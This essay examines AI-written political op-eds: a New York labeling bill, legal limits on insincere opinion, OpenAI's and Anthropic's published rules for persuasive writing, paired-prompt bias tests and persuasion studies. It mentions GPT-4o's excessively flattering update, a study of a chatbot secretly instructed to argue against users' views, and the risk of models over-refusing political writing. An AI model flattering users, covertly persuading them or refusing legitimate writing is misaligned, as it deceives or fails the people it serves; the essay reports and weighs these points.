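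Press freedom groups have a more basic objection. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that the bill would force news organizations to use "the government's preferred messaging" (*New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*, 2026). Hilke Schellman, who teaches journalism at New York University, supports regulation more than he does but finds the term "substantial" too vague to follow. Unions back the bill for the same reason they want AI rules in their contracts, but a labeling law would add only one enforceable duty.

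On November 20 Hochul vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that their output may be inaccurate. Jon Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that she objected partly because the bill could cover expressive content not meant to be factual and might violate free-speech protections. Opponents of the FAIR News Act can make a similar argument about opinion. Still, she has signed a law on labeling AI performers in advertisements, so the veto isn't a reliable guide to what she will do.

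### What the law leaves alone

Even if every claim in court succeeded and Hochul signed the bill, most of the disputed texts would still be lawful. The Mississippi column could not be libelous because it named nobody. The fake tan column in The Irish Times accused Irish women in general, a group far too large for any one of them to sue. The Klan note made no accusation against a living person. Joan Williams could fairly complain that Insights had misread her article on LGBTQ+ rights, but such misreadings are rarely libelous.

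Slanted argument is also lawful, and in the United States the Constitution protects it. In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticized. The government therefore can't order a newspaper to present the other side, whether or not a machine writes it.

The law addresses insincere opinion in only a few areas, including the English defense of honest opinion and American securities law. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that a company selling shares can be liable for stating an opinion it doesn't hold. Courts can therefore investigate whether somebody believed what they said, at least when they have company emails as evidence and investors can prove losses. But a newspaper reader who changed their mind about tariffs because of an op-ed nobody believed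 has no loss a court could measure.

Someone could use a chatbot to write one op-ed for a tariff and another against it in the same afternoon, then send each to 50 different newspapers without believing either. If they lied about their identity to get paid, that might be fraud. If they signed a false attestation about AI, a newspaper might sue for breach of contract, though it would struggle to show much damage. If they used their real name, asked for no money and defamed no one, they probably wouldn't have broken any American law. A reader who noticed could write a letter to the editor.

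## How should AI systems handle requests to argue a contested political position?

Anyone can ask a chatbot for one op-ed supporting a tariff and another opposing it, so the chatbot's developer influences the outcome before any editor does. The newsroom cases are evidence about people and institutions, such as which editors checked an article and which contributors hid their use of AI. None tested how a model should respond to a request, so any lessons for AI systems are inferences.

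### What developers tell their models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a published document that describes how it wants its models to behave. Models should still approach questions objectively by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. So the model should present both sides when a user asks whether tariffs are a good idea, but should write an op-ed in favor of tariffs if the user requests one.

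In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) said that the model should, for example, argue for limiting city buildings to three stories if a user asks, and not refuse because the limit could prevent growth. It should even argue that Stalin was a good leader, although the sample answer first mentions that his regime killed millions. OpenAI called refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "a form of agenda," because it implicitly favors the status quo.

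In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and in practice, so the older examples are probably still a fair guide. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach a model little about difficult cases.

In the 2025 version, the main limit on political persuasion was a ban on targeted manipulation. A model could write a candidate's speech for a broad audience, but not a letter that played on a neighbor's insecurities. This rule clearly allows most op-eds, but it is harder to apply to one for a magazine read by retired people, because a good op-ed will probably mention what those readers worry about.

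By default, OpenAI's 2025 honesty rule barred models from misleading "the user, developer, or third parties", and a newspaper's readers are third parties. But users could explicitly override the rule, and OpenAI relied on its usage policies to stop customers from deceiving other people. Those policies also prohibited political campaigning and generating political messages at scale.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying if it writes a persuasive essay at a user's request. Under the constitution, Claude should be able to make the strongest case for a view it doesn't hold, but generally shouldn't volunteer opinions on divisive issues.

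Fortune (2025) described the instructions that Anthropic was then adding to every conversation. Claude was to use neutral terms, avoid persuasive rhetoric, and be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test," which means describing a position well enough that its supporters would accept the description as their own. The rule against persuasive rhetoric presumably applied to Claude's own answers and not to op-eds that users requested, since a good op-ed needs such rhetoric.

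Both companies therefore treat a request for a political op-ed mainly as a writing job, but their models don't always follow the rules. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) found significant gaps between developers' published rules and their models' behavior. One example was an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Spec prohibited. Flattery is a particular problem for op-ed writers, who need to learn about flaws in their arguments before an editor finds them.

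### How to test whether a model is even-handed

Anthropic tests its models with paired prompts, which are requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, then that it weakens it. A test using op-eds on steel tariffs would work like this:

1. The testers write two requests that differ only in the side they take. One asks for 700 words arguing that steel tariffs help American workers, and the other for 700 words arguing that they hurt them.
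2. They send the requests in separate conversations, so that the first op-ed can't affect the second.
3. Another language model, the grader, compares the quality of the two op-eds, including how fully they develop their arguments and what evidence they use.
4. The grader checks each op-ed for hedging, meaning acknowledgments of the other side, and for refusal.
5. The testers repeat this on many topics and combine the grades.

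Suppose the results for tariffs are as follows:

| | Op-ed for tariffs | Op-ed against tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Four developed arguments with figures | Three brief arguments, no figures |
| Hedging | Opens by warning that most economists disagree | None |
| Refusal | No | No |

The model wrote both op-eds, one for tariffs and one against, so a test that only counted refusals would show no problem. But the op-ed for tariffs had better arguments and a warning that undermined them, while the one against had weaker arguments stated with full confidence. The model treated the two sides unequally, though it isn't obvious which side did better.

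In November 2025 Anthropic published a comparison of the even-handedness of its own models and those of four competitors. According to Fortune, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a poor guide to current chatbots.

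Anthropic designed the test and used it to grade its own models, which is an obvious weakness. It did release the prompts, and it repeated some of the grading with GPT-5 in place of Claude. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1* (Shen, Appel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two graders' ratings correlated at 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing views and 0.82 for refusals, out of a maximum of 1. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude seemed to put more weight than GPT-5 on whether both answers had equally good substance and presentation. The choice of grader could easily explain the three-point gap between Claude and Gemini, but probably not Llama 4's much lower score.

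Plushcap, a site that summarizes company blogs, notes that the test also focused on American politics and on single exchanges. A contributor who spends an hour revising an op-ed with a chatbot may end up with something quite different from its first answer.

More seriously, equal treatment can be inaccurate. If one side has much better evidence, a model can make the two op-eds equally convincing only by presenting the weaker evidence more skillfully or by inventing evidence. None of the three grades measures whether the facts are true. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition or measure (Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025)).

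OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that uses about 500 prompts to look for five kinds of bias. One kind is emphasizing a single perspective when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer. That definition makes sense for ordinary questions, but it doesn't cover op-ed requests. OpenAI also found moderate bias when prompts were emotionally charged, which may matter more for op-eds because anger often prompts people to write them.

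The wording of researchers' prompts can also affect the results, a problem that *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) examines in studies of models' political stances. Its labeling rules classify a furious rant that ends by asking for an essay as a request for writing help. A model that does well on neatly matched requests may do worse on such a rant.

### Slant and sameness

A model might also favor one side without being asked. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested models on politicians' social media posts from several countries. The models' stances were inconsistent overall, but some models were consistent on particular issues, and several had similar stances. On American posts, for example, DeepSeek-R1 supported inclusive immigration policies and freedom of speech.

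Two of the models were mostly agreeable. EuroLLM supported every political group more often than it opposed it, and DictaLM never opposed any group. An agreeable model's effect on opinion pages could be harder to notice than a slanted model's, because it would give each contributor a more confident version of what they already thought rather than push many op-eds in the same direction.

There is less evidence on whether models keep producing the same arguments for a given side. Similar stances make this more likely, but two models can agree with a post for different reasons. Paired prompts can't detect this repetition, because a model could give everyone who opposed tariffs the same op-ed and everyone who supported them another, and still get a perfect score if the two were equally good.

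A newspaper could test this fairly cheaply. It could ask a model for the same op-ed 100 times, wording the request differently each time, and count the distinct arguments. It could then compare that count with the number in 100 op-eds on the same subject that people submitted before ChatGPT was released.

### What is at stake for readers

Op-eds change people's minds. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned members of the public and policy professionals to read one of five op-eds or none. Readers moved toward the op-ed's position by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and an effect remained a month later. Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts. But the participants read the op-eds because researchers asked them to, and most newspaper readers skip most op-eds.

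Current models are also very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems persuaded people more reliably than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, even when the human experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

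The AI's advantage seems to have come from producing a lot of information quickly. Coached experts could match it when it was limited to human speed and message length. An op-ed is already limited to about 800 words, and readers can't ask follow-up questions. So a machine-written op-ed is probably about as persuasive as a good human one, and the bigger change is that anyone can now produce one.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. After eight weeks, their views had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly zero to 0.069), about as little as a campaign advertisement changes opinions of a candidate. One conversation in which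 the chatbot argued openly moved people about ten times as much.

Hidden slant in a writing tool could still be harmful despite the small effect. The average included everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, no matter how rarely they discussed basic income with it. In the autocomplete experiments, people had to write about the disputed issue while reading biased suggestions, and their views moved more. Someone drafting an op-ed with such a tool is in much the same position.

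These results suggest that an open argument is likely to change more readers' minds than hidden hints in a chatbot's other answers. Opinion pages exist to publish open arguments, so this isn't a reason to ban them, but it does make it more important that readers can find someone to defend them.

### Four ways to respond

A model could refuse to write political op-eds. This would stop some contributors from breaking newspapers' rules and make it harder again to fake authors. But somebody would have to decide which positions are too contested. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* warns that OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. A refusal would also affect a nurse writing about her ward more than a senator with a speechwriter, and it would prevent students from using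 the model to prepare for a debate.

A second option is to write equally well for any side, as both companies broadly intend. The user remains responsible for the argument, and people with unpopular views get the same help as everyone else. But a model can treat each request fairly and still produce far more op-eds for one side. If 900 accounts each request an op-ed for a tariff and 100 each request one against it, the model will write nine times as many in favor. It can't tell from a single request whether that imbalance reflects public opinion or one lobbying firm with 800 accounts.

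The model could also write the op-ed and state that the piece is advocacy. This would work best as a note outside the article that gives the strongest objection the article leaves out and lists the facts the person signing it should check. A bare reminder that the article is one-sided would be almost useless, because the user asked for that. But the user will delete even a good note before submitting the piece, so neither the editor nor the reader will see it. If the note did reach readers, the label experiments suggest that it might not make the argument much less persuasive.

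Finally, the model could ask for the user's own reasons before writing. This should reduce the risk that contributors unknowingly adopt reasons the model supplies, and it would give the model better material. OpenAI takes a similar approach in a passage of the new Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes. It wants its model to raise considerations a user might have overlooked, such as that they might regret an angry email, and then let the user decide.

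The objection to asking for reasons is that it can be intrusive and easy to evade. A speechwriter may have a good purpose for the speech but no personal reasons for supporting the policy. Someone with no view can type "because it will hurt the economy," and the model will expand that into four paragraphs. OpenAI also warns that a model that "privately decides" what a user really wants risks paternalism. Letting users skip the question avoids most of that problem, but the people who most need to answer it are probably the most likely to skip it.

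The public may not agree on which of these responses is best. OpenAI reported that people's preferences matched its own rules about 80% of the time, but political content was one of the areas where they differed.

For most op-ed requests, a combination seems better than any one of the four approaches. The model would write for either side, ask one optional question if the user has given no reasons, and add the list of objections and facts to check. This would take an honest contributor perhaps a minute, though it would do little to stop someone dishonest.

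### An economist with a settled view

Suppose an economist who has opposed tariffs for 20 years asks a chatbot to cut her 1,500-word draft against them to 800 words. The draft contains her reasons, and her published work could confirm that she has long held the view. Refusing would therefore protect nobody from an insincere argument, and asking for her reasons would only annoy her.

The main risk is still that the shorter version drops a condition and overstates her view. A short list of the qualifications the chatbot removed and any claims it added would be more useful to her than a general warning about AI. She could also use the list to tell the editor what the chatbot did.

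A model with web access could look up the newspaper's rules and warn the writer that some papers would reject the result. If she is writing for The New York Times, the warning would come too late, because she broke the paper's rule when she pasted the draft into the model.

### A column by someone who doesn't exist

A user might ask for a first-person column in the voice of a 29-year-old immigrant who is angry about fake tan. Novelists and teachers could have ordinary reasons to make the same request, and a model that refused to invent any narrator would be useless for fiction.

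But if the user says they plan to submit the column to a newspaper as the work of a real person, the model should decline to write the invented life story, because the editor and readers would believe it. The model should offer to help the user make the argument under their own name instead. The deception is the same whichever side the column takes, so writing equally well for every side does not justify it.

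OpenAI's 2025 rules didn't clearly require this refusal. They protected third parties from deception by default but let users override that, and they left much to the usage policies. Anthropic's approach may leave more room for refusal, since Mowshowitz describes it as relying more on character than on rules, but that depends on how Claude behaves in practice.

A refusal would stop only users who admitted their plan, since others could claim the column was a short story. Much like an attestation, it would still have some value because those users would have to lie to get the column.

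The user's later requests may also reveal the plan, because an invented author has to answer the editor, as the one published by The Irish Times did. If someone pastes in an editor's questions and asks for a childhood memory to answer them, the chat contains much stronger evidence of deception than the friendly emails the editor receives. A developer could reasonably train a model to stop helping at that point. The model would sometimes refuse a ghostwriter working for a real person, so it should first ask whether the memory is supposed to be true.

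### Counterarguments for every column

In the third request, a publisher wants a tool that automatically generates opposing views below every column. No columnist has asked for them, and nobody will be in the conversation to answer questions. The publisher gives the instruction as a developer, and OpenAI's 2025 rules gave developers broad freedom to choose a model's perspective.

Refusing to write counterarguments at all would be excessive, but the Los Angeles Times note about the Klan showed the danger of writing one for every column. The 2025 Model Spec told models to avoid "false neutrality" when no valid opposing perspective exists. A developer could therefore have the model name the specific claim it disputes, and return nothing if it can't find a defensible objection.

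An AI tool that writes counterarguments to opinion columns would make mistakes in deciding when a column has no defensible objection, and that decision is political. If the tool found no objection to most columns from the left but several to every column from the right, it would be biased even if each objection was accurate. The publisher could test for this by giving the tool pairs of columns that argue opposite sides of the same policy equally well and counting how often it produced a counterargument to each side.

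An editor would also need to approve each note. Labeling the notes as advocacy would not replace that approval, because the Los Angeles Times had a disclaimer and still had to withdraw a note. A model can flag the notes it is least confident about, but it can also be wrong when it is confident, so the editor should read every note.

### What a model can know and what an editor must check

These three requests need different responses partly because the model has different information in each. The economist's draft contains her reasons, while a request for a fake columnist may contain nothing suspicious at all. Editors have access to other evidence:

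| Question | Evidence in the chat | What an editor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the author real? | Any request to invent a life | Identity documents, a phone call, payment details |
| Does the author hold the view? | Reasons the user typed, or a request for the opposite op-ed | Earlier work, and answers to unexpected questions |
| Who supplied the argument? | The user's words beside the model's | The contributor's account, and the chat if they share it |
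| Are the facts true? | Sources, if the model searched for any | Whether the sources exist and support the claims |
| Should the paper publish it? | Very little | The other submissions, and what the paper has already run |

The developer can check whether many accounts are requesting the same political message, which neither the editor nor the model in a single chat can do. This is the only practical way to detect a lobbying firm that uses 800 accounts, but it requires monitoring what people write about politics, and many honest users would object to that.

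A chatbot could offer a short record of what the user supplied and what the model added, which the contributor could choose to send to the editor with the op-ed. Such a record would have helped the Financial Times explain who condensed Ricardo Hausmann's column. Contributors could edit the record or leave it out, so it would mainly help honest people show what they had done.

Chat records wouldn't help much with someone who wants op-eds both for and against tariffs. If they ask for both in one chat, the record will show that, but a debate coach's record would look the same. If they use a separate chat for each op-ed, each record will show an ordinary request from someone who seems to have made up their mind.
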